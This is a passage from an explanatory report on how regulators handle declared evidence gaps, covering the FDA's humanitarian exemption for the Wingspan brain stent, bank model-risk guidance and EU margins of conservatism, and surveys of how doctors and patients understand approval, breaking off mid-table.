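Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Humanitarian Use Devices* (1996), the FDA can withdraw an approval if it determines that the device is ineffective or that there is no reasonable basis for concluding that the probable benefit outweighs the risk. But the law doesn't oblige the company to run a trial that might show either. The company must report periodically on clinical experience with the device and update its case that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA may also require a study after approval.

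### Limits on use and price

The disease must affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States. Before Congress raised the limit in 2016, it had to affect fewer than 4,000. A company can seek an exemption for a subset of patients with a common disease, but it must show that the subset is medically plausible, not arbitrary. There must also be no comparable device on the market, apart from other exempted devices. If a comparable device later receives ordinary approval for the same use, the FDA may withdraw the exemption.

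The 8,000 limit applies to the number of people with the disease, not the number of devices sold. A company that ships more than 8,000 devices has to explain how many each patient needs, but it can keep selling them.

Before doctors at a hospital can use the device, an institutional review board, a committee that oversees research on people, must approve its use. Since 2017, a suitable local committee at the hospital can give this approval instead. Either body can approve use in general rather than patient by patient. In an emergency, a doctor can use the device first and notify the board within five days.

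Federal law doesn't require doctors to obtain patients' informed consent to treatment with an exempted device, although state law generally requires consent to surgery. A review board can require that patients receive written information. The FDA suggests it could include the known risks and how the device is supposed to work.

Companies originally had to sell exempted devices without profit. If the price is above $250, an accountant or a responsible person at the company must verify that it doesn't exceed the costs of research, development, manufacture and distribution. Congress has since allowed profits on devices labelled for children, and on other devices if children don't get the disease or if developing a children's version is impracticable or unsafe. The ban on profit now applies mainly to companies that could have made a version for children but haven't, which gives them a reason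 to make one.

Even then, the FDA limits how many devices a company can sell at a profit each year. It calculates the limit by multiplying the number of devices one patient needs by 8,000. If a disease affects 3,000 people who each need two devices, the company can profit from 16,000 sales, although the patients need only 6,000 devices. According to the FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption* page, a company can sell more than its limit, but not at a profit.

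The regulations in force in July 2026 still contained the 8,000 ceiling and the required label sentence. In January 2025, the FDA made minor updates to its guidance to cover applications that companies submit in parts.

### The evidence for Wingspan in 2005

Wingspan is a mesh tube that doctors place in a narrowed brain artery after widening it with a balloon. *Trends in Intracranial Stenting Among Medicare Beneficiaries in the United States, 2006–2010* (Gupta, Desai and colleagues, 2013) reports that fatty deposits in brain arteries cause 8% to 10% of ischaemic strokes, in which part of the brain loses its blood supply. That is far more than 4,000 people a year, the exemption's ceiling at the time, but the approval covered only patients whom drugs had failed to help.

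In its approval letter, the FDA (2005) permitted the stent for "improving cerebral artery lumen diameter", which means widening the artery. In a later letter, the FDA (2013) confirmed that this was the probable benefit it had found. Patients want to avoid another stroke, so the width of the artery was a surrogate endpoint.

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit* describes the company's laboratory tests, experiments on rabbits, and single-arm study of 45 patients at 12 centres. Doctors successfully treated 44 of the patients. Within 30 days, two of those 44 (4.5%) had died or had a stroke on the treated side of the brain. The company compared its results with published studies of similar patients.

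The FDA considered 4.5% favourable because it estimated the risk without the procedure at over 20%. But the 4.5% came from two events among 44 patients, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 15%. The agency didn't say in its letter what period the 20% covers. Other researchers put the yearly risk for patients with severe narrowing at about 23%. If the FDA's estimate was also yearly, it compared one month of risk with the stent to a year of risk without it.

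### Stenting before the trial

In 2006, Medicare decided to pay for brain stenting only within clinical trials. The FDA had allowed general sale, so the two agencies responded differently to the same evidence gap. Medicare kept to its decision in 2008, when Boston Scientific, then the stent's maker, asked for broader coverage.

Gupta and colleagues counted 838 stenting procedures among older people in traditional Medicare from 2006 to 2010. The annual number rose from 35 to 258 over that period. The researchers think that the exemption and Medicare's payment policy slowed the spread of stenting. They point out that devices for removing clots after a stroke, which were cleared through an ordinary route and fully paid for by Medicare, spread much faster. This comparison can't separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of the lack of payment. Doctors may also have had more use for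 clot removal.

In 2010, 12.9% of these patients died within 30 days of the procedure, whereas earlier studies had reported 0% to 6%. Some of those studies included younger patients, which may explain part of the difference.

Refusing to approve Wingspan would not have ended brain stenting. The *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, notes that doctors had already used stents in the brain that were designed for other arteries, such as those of the heart.

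### SAMMPRIS

The National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, a public body, funded SAMMPRIS, the randomised trial that tested whether Wingspan prevented strokes. *Stenting versus Aggressive Medical Therapy for Intracranial Arterial Stenosis* (Chimowitz, Lynn and colleagues, 2011) reports the results. The manufacturer supplied the stents and paid for some of the monitoring, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

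The trial began in November 2008 at 50 American sites. Patients had a brain artery narrowed by 70% to 99% and had recently had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief episode of stroke-like symptoms. All received intensive medical treatment: aspirin, a second anti-clotting drug for 90 days, control of blood pressure and cholesterol, and help changing their habits. Half were randomly assigned to get the stent as well.

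The researchers planned to enrol 764 patients but stopped at 451. In April 2011, the trial's independent safety board recommended ending enrolment because strokes and deaths were much more common in the stent group. The trial had no preset rule for stopping on safety grounds. The board also had calculations showing virtually no chance that the stent would prove beneficial if enrolment continued.

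| Outcome | Stent and medical treatment (224 patients) | Medical treatment alone (227 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stroke or death within 30 days | 33 (14.7%) | 13 (5.8%) |
| Brain haemorrhage with symptoms within 30 days | 10 | 0 |
| Later stroke in the area supplied by the narrowed artery | 13 | 13 |
| Estimated one-year rate of the trial's main outcome | 20.0% | 12.2% |

The stent therefore caused early harm without any sign of preventing later strokes. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the difference between the groups was 8.9 percentage points at 30 days and 9.0 points at three years.

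Inexperience among the doctors is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a committee reviewed each doctor's 20 most recent cases before choosing who would place the stents.

The 2005 evidence had been misleading about both treatments. The early risk with the stent was about three times the 4.5% found in the original study, though still within the range that such a small study allowed. Patients on medical treatment alone did much better than earlier research had suggested. Chimowitz and colleagues had expected 24.7% of them to have a stroke or die within two years, but the rate after one year was about half that. A control group in the original study might have revealed the lower risk on medical treatment.

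### Why the FDA kept the stent on the market

In December 2011, the consumer group Public Citizen asked the FDA to withdraw Wingspan's approval and order a recall. The agency consulted its outside advisers in March 2012. The Gray Sheet's *Neuro Panel* reports that they concluded the probable benefits no longer outweighed the risks. The FDA's *Narrowed Indications for Use for the Stryker Wingspan Stent System* gives a milder account, in which the advisers agreed that there was no evidence of benefit for most patients, but some considered the stent an important option for a specific group.

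The FDA refused the petition in August 2012 and narrowed the approved use instead. Patients now had to be between 22 and 80 years old and to meet four further conditions:

- They had suffered at least two strokes despite intensive medical treatment.
- The latest stroke was more than seven days before the procedure.
- The artery was 70% to 99% narrowed.
- They had recovered well enough to score 3 or less on a standard disability scale.

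The FDA also approved new training for doctors and ordered Stryker, which had taken over the stent, to run a post-market study.

The agency argued that SAMMPRIS had mostly tested a different group, since only 33 of its 451 patients closely resembled those in the 2005 study. Among these 33, the rate of stroke or death was 12.5% with the stent and 12.2% without it. The FDA acknowledged that such a small, unplanned comparison could not be conclusive. It therefore continued to rely on the 2005 study for evidence of a probable benefit.

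It was reasonable to question whether the SAMMPRIS results applied to patients who had run out of other treatments, but that doubt was much weaker support for believing that the stent helped them. Even if the rates were the same, those patients would have undergone brain surgery for no gain. The agency was also still comparing the original study with historical estimates, after SAMMPRIS had shown how misleading such estimates could be. The final SAMMPRIS analyses, published in 2013, found no group that benefited, even among patients with damage from several strokes who had already been taking anti-clotting drugs.

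### Leaving questions for a later study

The FDA wrote its 2019 guidance on uncertainty for ordinary device approvals, but the guidance also helps in judging this decision. Two of its reasons for accepting an evidence gap applied to Wingspan's narrowed use: the patients had no other approved device, and a large trial would have been hard to run. SAMMPRIS took 29 months to enrol 33 patients like those in the 2005 study, and at that pace enrolling 764 would take more than fifty years. A trial designed for this group would presumably enrol them faster, but perhaps not fast enough.

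WEAVE, the study that the FDA ordered, was an easier test for the stent. It measured strokes and deaths in the first 72 hours after the procedure and had no comparison group. According to Endovascular Today's *FDA Advises of Increased Adverse Outcomes With Off-Label Use of Stryker's Wingspan* (2019), doctors at 24 sites treated 198 patients. Of the 152 who met the FDA's conditions, 2.6% had a stroke or died, compared with 23.9% of the 46 who did not meet them.

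Alexander, Zauner and colleagues (2019), in *WEAVE Trial*, conclude that the stent has an "excellent safety profile" when experienced doctors use it in suitable patients. The low rate suggests that careful selection and training reduced the immediate danger. But WEAVE can't show whether these patients did better than they would have on drugs alone, the question SAMMPRIS left open for them. Getting the answer about safety also took almost seven years.

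The higher rate among the other patients is harder to interpret because some of them had had a very recent stroke or were severely disabled, so they may have been in greater danger with or without the stent. Doctors were still using the device outside its approved use. Even in a study that the FDA had ordered, almost a quarter of the patients did not meet the conditions of the approval.

The FDA (2019) responded by reminding doctors to follow the label. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who had criticised the original approval, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the warning was excellent. Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen still wanted the stent withdrawn. "You can't have off-label use of a product that isn't on the market," he said. Withdrawal would also have made the stent unavailable to the patients the FDA was trying to protect, and some doctors might have gone back to using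 other stents.

### What the label sentence left out

Anyone who read Wingspan's label in 2005 could see that nobody had shown the stent to be effective. This disclosure may have helped restrain its use, since Medicare limited payment because of the same lack of evidence. But it did not stop doctors from treating hundreds of older patients with the stent before the trial results came out, or require the manufacturer to find out whether it worked.

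The sentence also mentioned only the gap in evidence about effectiveness. The evidence on safety came from the same 44 treated patients, and SAMMPRIS found that the immediate danger was much greater than those patients' results had suggested. A patient could reasonably have understood from the sentence that the stent might not help, without realising how uncertain its risks were.

The required sentence also stays the same when new evidence arrives, so a device that has done worse than drugs in a randomised trial carries the same wording as one that nobody has tested in such a trial. Stryker prints the sentence in the patient guide for Wingspan. Since 2012, the patient labelling has also had to describe the SAMMPRIS results, from which patients can learn far more about the choice they face.

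The directions for doctors now declare some gaps more precisely. The version in Stryker (2019) lists groups of patients for whom neither safety nor probable benefit has been established, including people with new or unstable symptoms within 24 hours of treatment. A doctor can check before the procedure whether a patient belongs to one of these groups.

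## Bank models with known limitations

The maker of a humanitarian device must print a sentence about the missing evidence, but it pays no charge for the gap. Bank supervisors, however, can require a bank that calculates its capital with a flawed model to hold more capital until it repairs the model.

### Why banks use their own models to set capital

A bank lends mostly borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. Its capital comes mainly from shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the Basel rules, which central banks and supervisors agree internationally, a bank needs capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. A €100 loan therefore needs €8 of capital if its risk weight is 100%, and €4 if it is 50%.

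The first Basel rules, in 1988, did not let banks model credit risk themselves. The second set, in 2004, let a bank estimate some of the risks if its supervisor agreed. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed banking rules, describes this history in its discussion paper *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026). A bank has years of records on its own borrowers, so its estimates may be more accurate than a standard table. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, makes this argument in *Taming internal models* (2021). At the time, more than 60 of those banks were using at least one model of their own.

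A loan model estimates the probability of default, the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a year. It may also estimate the loss severity, the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults. The expected loss is the product of these two estimates and the amount lent.

The bank has a reason to prefer low estimates of risk because they reduce the capital it must hold. *Severity over quantity*, an ECB working paper by Beyer and Kund, cites research by Behn and colleagues on loans whose risk banks had modelled themselves. Interest rates and actual defaults on those loans rose while the banks' estimated default rates fell.

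Supervisors have mostly let banks use imperfect models, because ignoring the models would avoid the problem but could encourage riskier lending. The EBA mentions a proposal from Thomas Hoenig, a former senior official at a US bank regulator, to require capital equal to 10% of a bank's assets, however risky they are. The EBA objects that a bank would then need as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, and would be tempted to make the risky one because it pays more interest. Supervisors have tried to control the resulting model risk, which is the possibility of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused.

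### Checking and adjusting a model

Validation checks whether a model performs as expected and where it stops being reliable. The Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank and also supervises banks, describes this process in its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions and compare its predictions with what later happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 4% did, they need to find out why.

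Effective challenge is critical review by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get it changed. An analyst who finds a serious fault but can't persuade the trading desk to act on it has not provided effective challenge.

An overlay is an adjustment to a model's output to account for something the model misses. Suppose a mortgage model relies on data from ten years of low interest rates. When rates rise sharply, the bank might add a fifth to the predicted losses until it has rebuilt the model.

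### The 2011 guidance on limitations

For fifteen years, the main American document on model risk was guidance that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. It was issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

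The agencies expected banks to account for the uncertainty in every model. If a bank couldn't validate a model before using it, for instance because it lacked data, it was supposed to document this, tell users and senior managers, and compensate with other controls. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was not supposed to use the model, except under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them.

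In the guidance, the agencies also warned about conservatism, the practice of deliberately erring on the side of caution. Choosing an extreme value from a model's range of outcomes isn't cautious if the range is wrong. For example, a model fitted to ten calm years might put a once-in-a-century loss at €50 million, when a model that included the last crisis would put it at €200 million. A bank that plans for the €50 million loss may believe it is being careful. The agencies therefore wanted banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed, and to explain it to the people using the model. They also recognised that a bank with a comfortable safety margin might stop trying to improve the model, and that users might discount the output if it was always too pessimistic.

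### Using a model before validation is finished

The three agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

Validation still generally comes before a model's first use. But the Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may sometimes have to start earlier, for instance because of an urgent business need. In that case, sound practice is to:

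- pay greater attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it;
- inform the relevant stakeholders of those limitations;
- choose suitable controls, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

When criminals find a new way to defraud a bank's customers, waiting three months to validate a model that detects the fraud could be expensive. In the meantime, the bank might let the model flag payments for staff to examine but not block them, tell the staff that nobody has checked how it performs on business accounts, and count its false alarms every day. If the model turns out to be poor, the bank will have wasted some staff time but won't have frozen thousands of accounts.

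This is a sensible way to handle an untested property, because the bank tells users about the gap and limits the harm while validators finish their work. But the agencies set no deadline for that work, and the bank decides who counts as a relevant stakeholder, so staff it leaves out may not know to allow for the limitation. The new text has no direct equivalent of the 2011 statement that a bank should stop or tightly constrain the use of a significantly deficient model, or of the warning about conservatism.

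### Models whose workings the bank can't see

Many banks buy models from outside companies, which may withhold evidence such as the code, the data or the method. The Federal Reserve says the principles still apply, so the bank's own staff or outside experts must validate the product. The bank should try to understand the model's design, the data behind it and how well it has performed.

A bank can check some of this without the vendor's help. If a purchased credit score is supposed to identify borrowers with a 1% chance of default, the bank can count how many of them default. If the score is consistently too optimistic, the results can also support an overlay. But this check works only after enough borrowers have had time to default, and the bank may learn little from it about how the score would perform in a recession.

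The 2011 guidance put more of the burden on vendors, who were supposed to provide test results and state the model's assumptions, its limitations and where its use might be problematic. Under the 2026 guidance, a bank should still seek to understand the product, but it can no longer show a reluctant vendor a passage that says what vendors should provide.

### Guidance without supervisory criticism

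The agencies also state that failing to follow the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulations adopted in 2021 had already stopped examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, so this is a smaller concession than it sounds. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes the limit clearer by stating that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism.

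An examiner can therefore still object to an unvalidated model, but not solely because the bank ignored the guidance. Establishing other grounds may be hard before the model has caused any losses. In return, banks can spend less time checking models that hardly matter. The OCC had already tried to reduce this work in 2025 by clarifying that it did not require small community banks to validate their models every year.

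The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces material such as text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI are still covered, so the guidance applies to a machine-learning model that scores loan applications but not to a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. The agencies leave banks to set controls for the excluded tools through their own risk management practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, announces that the agencies will issue a request for information on how banks use AI.

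The agencies understandably didn't want to apply principles for statistical models to systems that work very differently. But informing users of limitations and restricting the use of an unvalidated system are reasonable precautions for a chatbot too, and a new technology is likely to have more untested properties than an old one.

### The British principles

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks in the United Kingdom, expects more of the banks it covers. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate capital for credit or trading risks. Each bank must make a senior manager responsible for its overall approach to model risk, so the PRA can question a particular person when something goes wrong.

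Four of the five principles cover identifying, governing, developing and validating models. The fifth covers what to do when a model performs badly. The bank needs procedures for overlays and other adjustments, including independent review, and for restricting a model's use and reporting exceptions to senior managers. An overlay can itself be wrong, so in the mortgage example, someone other than the person who added 20% to the losses would have to ask why they chose that figure.

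The PRA's definition of a model is also wider than the American one, which covers only methods that produce quantitative estimates. The PRA includes systems with qualitative output, so a British bank can't assume that a system is exempt because it produces words instead of numbers.

### The margin of conservatism

Written caveats only work if someone reads and acts on them. In the EU, a bank must also quantify the known weaknesses of a credit model and add that amount, called the margin of conservatism, to the estimated risk.

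The method is set out in the EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017). The bank first lists every deficiency that could bias the estimate or make it more uncertain. It then corrects the biases as far as it can, which may raise or lower the estimate. The result is its best estimate. The margin covers the uncertainty that remains, including any that the corrections themselves introduced, and has three parts:

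- Category A covers problems with data and methods, such as missing default dates or out-of-date credit ratings.
- Category B covers changes that make the past a poorer guide to the future, such as looser lending standards or a new insolvency law.
- Category C is the general estimation error, which arises because the bank has observed only a limited number of borrowers.

Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to companies and expects to lose 45% of the amount owed when one defaults. Its best estimate is that 2.0% will default in a year. It adds 0.2 percentage points to that estimate because some older records lack default dates, 0.1 because it recently relaxed its lending standards, and 0.3 for general estimation error.

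| Step | Default rate | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best estimate | 2.0% | €9.0 million |
| Add category A | 2.2% | €9.9 million |
| Add category B | 2.3% | €10.35 million |
| Add category C | 2.6% | €11.7 million |

The expected loss rises by 30%, but the capital requirement rises by less, because the Basel formula adds less capital for each further increase in the default rate. For ordinary company loans with two and a half years left to run, the formula gives a requirement of about €92 million at a default rate of 2.0% and €99 million at 2.6%, an increase of about 7.5%.

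A bank can remove the margins for categories A and B once it has fixed the underlying problems, but the margin for category C must always be greater than zero, because no bank has unlimited data. The category C margin can still shrink as the bank gathers more data. If 2% of about 2,200 independent borrowers default, the standard error of that rate, a common measure of its imprecision, is 0.3 percentage points. With four times as many borrowers, it would be half that.

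A bank can therefore lower its capital requirement by repairing its data, but the saving may be small. If the bank in the example recovered the missing dates and removed the 0.2 points, its requirement would fall by roughly €2 million. Assuming capital costs ten percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the bank would save about €200,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of searching through old files. The EBA also expects the bank to plan repairs within a reasonable time, and emphasises that a margin doesn't replace the need to correct the model.

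The bank must keep a complete list of the deficiencies, show which parts of the model each one affects, and report the three categories separately to its managers. Separate reporting is useful because a manager who saw only the 2.6% could not tell whether the extra 0.6 points came from bad records, which the bank could fix, or from having few borrowers, which it may be unable to change.

### Add-ons for trading models

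A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies may also calculate its trading capital with a model. The traditional measure is value at risk, often the loss a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The model can't include everything that affects prices. For example, it might treat expected dividends as fixed. If the bank has sold options whose value depends on those dividends, a sudden dividend cut could cause losses the model wouldn't predict.

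British supervisors address this with a framework called "risks not in VaR" (value at risk). At least once a quarter, a bank must look for missing or poorly captured risks, estimate how much each could cost and hold capital against them. If it has enough price data, it can use a value-at-risk calculation. Otherwise it estimates the loss from a severe but plausible event. In general, it can't assume that a gain on one missing risk would offset a loss on another. If a dividend cut could cost £4 million and a second missing risk could cost £3 million, the starting point is £7 million, even if the two are unlikely to happen together.

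This framework depends on the bank noticing that a risk is missing. The latest Basel rules for trading include a more mechanical test, based on how often anyone trades at a real price. To keep a risk factor, such as the interest rate on a particular type of bond, in its main model, the bank needs one of the following:

- at least 24 real prices over the past year, with no 90-day period containing fewer than four;
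- at least 100 real prices over the past year.

Each day counts only once, and a price must come from an actual trade or a firm offer to trade. If a factor fails the test, the bank removes it from the main model and calculates a separate charge from a stressful scenario. This charge is usually higher than the model's, partly because the rules limit how far the bank can assume that losses on different factors will offset each other.

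Counting prices prevents a bank from avoiding the charge by claiming that its model is good, but thin trading is only a rough guide to risk. A bond may trade rarely because its owners are content to keep it. Trading can also dry up in a crisis, so a bank may face a higher charge just when it is losing money. Banks can reduce the problem by pooling their price records, since one bank may have prices that another lacks. The EU and the United Kingdom have postponed these rules.

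### When no borrower has defaulted

Some groups of borrowers, such as governments and large banks, hardly ever default. If a bank has lent to 300 of them and none has defaulted, the observed default rate is zero. Default is still possible, and the bank needs an estimate of its probability for its capital calculation.

It can ask how high the true rate could be before a clean record became surprising. Suppose each borrower has the same chance *p* of defaulting in a year. The chance that one borrower survives is 1 − *p*, and if defaults are independent, the chance that all *n* survive is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times:

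P(no defaults) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 95% confidence, the upper bound is the value of *p* that leaves only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting the formula equal to 1 minus the confidence level and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − (1 − confidence)^(1/*n*)

If none of 300 borrowers defaults in a year, the 95% upper confidence limit on the default rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%, so the true rate could still be about 1%. Dividing three by the number of borrowers gives nearly the same 95% limit.

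| Borrowers, none of whom defaulted | Bound at 50% confidence | Bound at 95% | Bound at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.69% | 2.95% | 4.50% |
| 300 | 0.23% | 0.99% | 1.52% |
| 3,000 | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.15% |

The latest Basel rules don't let a bank use a default rate below 0.05% for a company. To support that rate at 95% confidence, the bank would need about 6,000 borrowers and no defaults. Few banks lend to that many governments or large companies, so very low default rates for these borrowers are unverifiable in practice.

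Risk managers use most prudent estimation to extend this idea to borrowers with different credit ratings. Suppose a bank has 300 borrowers in its best grade, 400 in the middle and 300 in the weakest, and none has defaulted. If the ranking is right, the best grade is no riskier than the other two. The most pessimistic possibility is that all three are equally risky, so the bank uses all 1,000 borrowers to calculate an upper bound of 0.30% on the best grade's default rate. For the middle grade, it uses the 700 borrowers in the lower two grades and gets 0.43%. For the weakest, it uses only the 300 in that grade and gets 0.99%.

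The calculation assumes that every borrower in the sample has the same risk, or at least that the ranking is right. It also assumes that the bank recorded every default and that next year will resemble the year it observed. The 95% figure means that a true rate above 1% would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because a recession can cause many borrowers to default at once. A clean record in a good year is then much weaker evidence about a bad one. With a moderate link between borrowers (an asset correlation of 12% in the standard model of credit risk), the bound for 300 borrowers rises from 1% to about 2.8%. Observing the same 300 borrowers for five years also provides less information than observing 1,500 different ones, because many conditions persist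 from year to year.

The confidence level matters just as much. Raising it from 50% to 99% multiplies the bound for 300 borrowers by more than six. The data can't determine how cautious the bank should be, so someone has to decide, and a bank that pays for the caution will tend to choose a lower level than its supervisor would.

### The ECB's review of internal models

Between 2017 and 2019, supervisors inspected models at 65 of the euro area's largest banks to check whether the models met the rules and gave comparable results. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports 200 on-site investigations and more than 5,800 deficiencies that needed attention, about 30% of them of high severity.

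Of the investigations of models for loans to households and small businesses, 67% found at least one severe deficiency in the estimated probability of default. Of those that examined loss severity, 95% found at least one in that estimate. For loans to larger companies and banks, where defaults are rare, 96% of investigations found a severe deficiency in one of these estimates. Some banks had based their loss estimates on data that didn't represent their own borrowers.

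These figures probably overstate how bad a typical credit model was, because the ECB chose the most important and critical ones to inspect. Some findings also arose because national supervisors had previously interpreted the rules differently. The ECB concluded that banks could continue to use their models, provided they corrected the shortcomings.

The ECB issued or prepared 253 decisions, and 74% of them contained at least one limitation, a restriction on how the bank could use its model. The ECB said most of the limitations were multipliers or floors. With a multiplier of 1.3, for example, a bank that estimated a default rate of 2.0% would have to use 2.6%. A floor stops an estimate from falling below a set value. Other limitations can prohibit a bank from using a model for certain loans.

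The bank usually has to repair the model as well. More than 40% of these obligations were due 12 to 18 months after the decision, and a quarter were due sooner. A limitation linked to an obligation lasts until the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has met it, so if the repair is late, the supervisor doesn't have to prove again that the model is faulty.

Together, the limitations and the model changes that the ECB approved raised risk-weighted assets by an estimated 12%, or €275 billion, which corresponds to about €22 billion of capital at the 8% minimum. The ECB (2021) explained the increase by saying that banks held more risk than they had previously estimated, but it had also imposed limitations when the right level was highly uncertain. Some of the €275 billion therefore reflects uncertainty, and the true risk may turn out to be lower.

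Beyer and Kund studied 267 inspections from 2014 to 2020 that ended in a limitation. The number of deficiencies in a model did not significantly affect the size of the resulting add-on, but their severity did. The severe deficiencies mostly concerned how banks handled their data. Part of the link between severity and add-on size follows from the ECB's grading, which is based partly on a deficiency's effect on the bank's capital. Still, the finding suggests that a long list of declared limitations isn't necessarily worse than a short one, and that readers need to know which items matter.

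They also use a hypothetical example to show how margins and limitations fit together. Two banks make the same best estimate for the same borrower. One adds a margin for its model's weaknesses, and the other does not. If inspectors find the omission, they impose a limitation that raises the second bank's estimate to the level of the first. The second bank has still gained by holding less capital until the inspection. To discourage this, supervisors would have to inspect often or impose a limitation larger than the missing margin, because the limitation in the example only replaces that margin.

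### Whether the margins pile up

Banks have complained about the margin of conservatism since the EBA proposed it. In their response to the draft, the British lenders' associations BBA, BSA and CML supported most of the proposed categories of deficiency but opposed the detailed calculations. In its *EBF Response to the EBA Discussion Paper* (2026), the European Banking Federation argues that simplified rules should not make margins systematic or turn them into hidden minimums, especially for loans that rarely default. It also objects to rules that count the same caution twice, such as requiring a long-run average of losses on top of an estimate that already assumes a recession.

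The banks have a point about the arithmetic. The guidelines require them to add the three parts of the margin, which in the earlier example gives 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6 points. But if the three errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be large and in the same direction. The usual statistical method for independent errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a margin of 0.37 points and an expected loss of €10.7 million instead of €11.7 million.

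Simple addition is easier to defend when the errors might be connected. If a bank relaxes its lending standards while its records are poor, the two resulting errors could run in the same direction. Banks rarely have enough data to measure such a connection, so supervisors have to choose between simple addition, which may overstate the total, and a formula that may understate it.

The complaint that margins become routine is weaker for the general estimation error, because every estimate from limited data has some error. For the other two categories, the EBA already allows a margin of zero, requires any margin to be proportionate to the uncertainty, and tells banks not to let excessive adjustments distort their estimates. A bank that still carries a category A margin after ten years may not have fixed its records. The federation's members would also benefit from lower margins, and the ECB's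 inspectors found many models that needed more caution.

In its 2026 discussion paper, the EBA nevertheless accepts some of the criticism. It acknowledges that calculating margins for categories A and B may take more work than the risk justifies, and considers an optional simple method for cases that are complex or could lead to double counting. For category C, it reports that banks use very different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. One bank might add a single standard error (0.3 points in the example), while another adds enough to be 95% confident (about 0.5 points). The methods can also give "overly conservative results" for borrowers that rarely default.

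The European Banking Federation would accept the standard error as a common starting point for category C if banks could depart from it when they have very few observations or poor data. It also suggests ignoring deficiencies that affect only a very small share of the data. Both ideas would save work, but estimates based on very few observations most need an independent check, so banks would have to justify that exception convincingly.

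Supervisors sometimes decide that no margin can make an estimate reliable enough. If a bank can't estimate how much of an unused credit line its customers will draw before they default, draft EBA guidelines would let it assume that they draw at least the whole amount. The latest Basel rules go further for loans to banks and large companies, whose defaults are rare. A bank may still estimate how likely these borrowers are to default, but it must use the loss severity set in the rules.

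## Whether doctors and patients understand a declared gap

When a supervisor makes a bank add a margin to its risk estimates, the bank needs more capital whether or not anyone reads about the flaw behind the margin. But a sentence on a drug label about missing evidence helps only if a doctor or patient reads it, understands it and takes it into account. Researchers have used surveys and randomised experiments, mostly with invented drugs, to test whether they do.

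### What people assume approval means

Many people think approval guarantees more than it does. In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, surveyed 2,944 American adults. Of these, 39% believed the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

Doctors also overestimate what FDA approval requires. *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards* (Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 692 internists and specialists, 60% of those contacted. Of these, 73% wrongly thought that approval typically means a drug is as effective as others for the same condition. 70% thought approval requires a result that is both statistically significant and clinically important, meaning large enough to matter to patients.

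Only 1% of the doctors answered all three questions about approval correctly, but this figure understates what they know. The researchers accepted only one answer to the question about results, that the FDA strictly requires neither kind of result, although in practice it usually expects statistical significance. On the more useful question of whether a drug's benefits must outweigh its harms, 85% were right.

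The survey also asked about "breakthrough therapy", a designation that the FDA can give a drug when early evidence suggests an advantage over existing treatments. Of the doctors, 52% thought a drug needed strong evidence, such as randomised trials, to earn it. A later survey of oncologists and primary care doctors, *Physician Perceptions of FDA's Breakthrough Therapy Designation*, repeated some of the questions and found that doctors were still more likely than not to misunderstand the term.

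Patients often don't know that the FDA has different routes to approval. Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 American women with breast cancer for *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, and few knew about these routes. A patient who thinks all approved drugs have met the same standard of evidence has no reason to look for a statement about missing evidence.

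### Short explanations and the choice between two drugs

Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) describes a randomised trial that Schwartz and Woloshin also ran with their 2,944 participants. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one known only to lower cholesterol and the other known to reduce heart attacks. They also chose between a new heartburn drug and one that had been on the market for eight years.

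For each choice, one group received no explanation. A second group read a short one, saying either that a better cholesterol reading doesn't always mean fewer heart attacks or that the safety of a new drug takes time to establish. A third group read the same explanation plus advice on which kind of drug to ask for.

| Drug chosen | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
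| Cholesterol drug known to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
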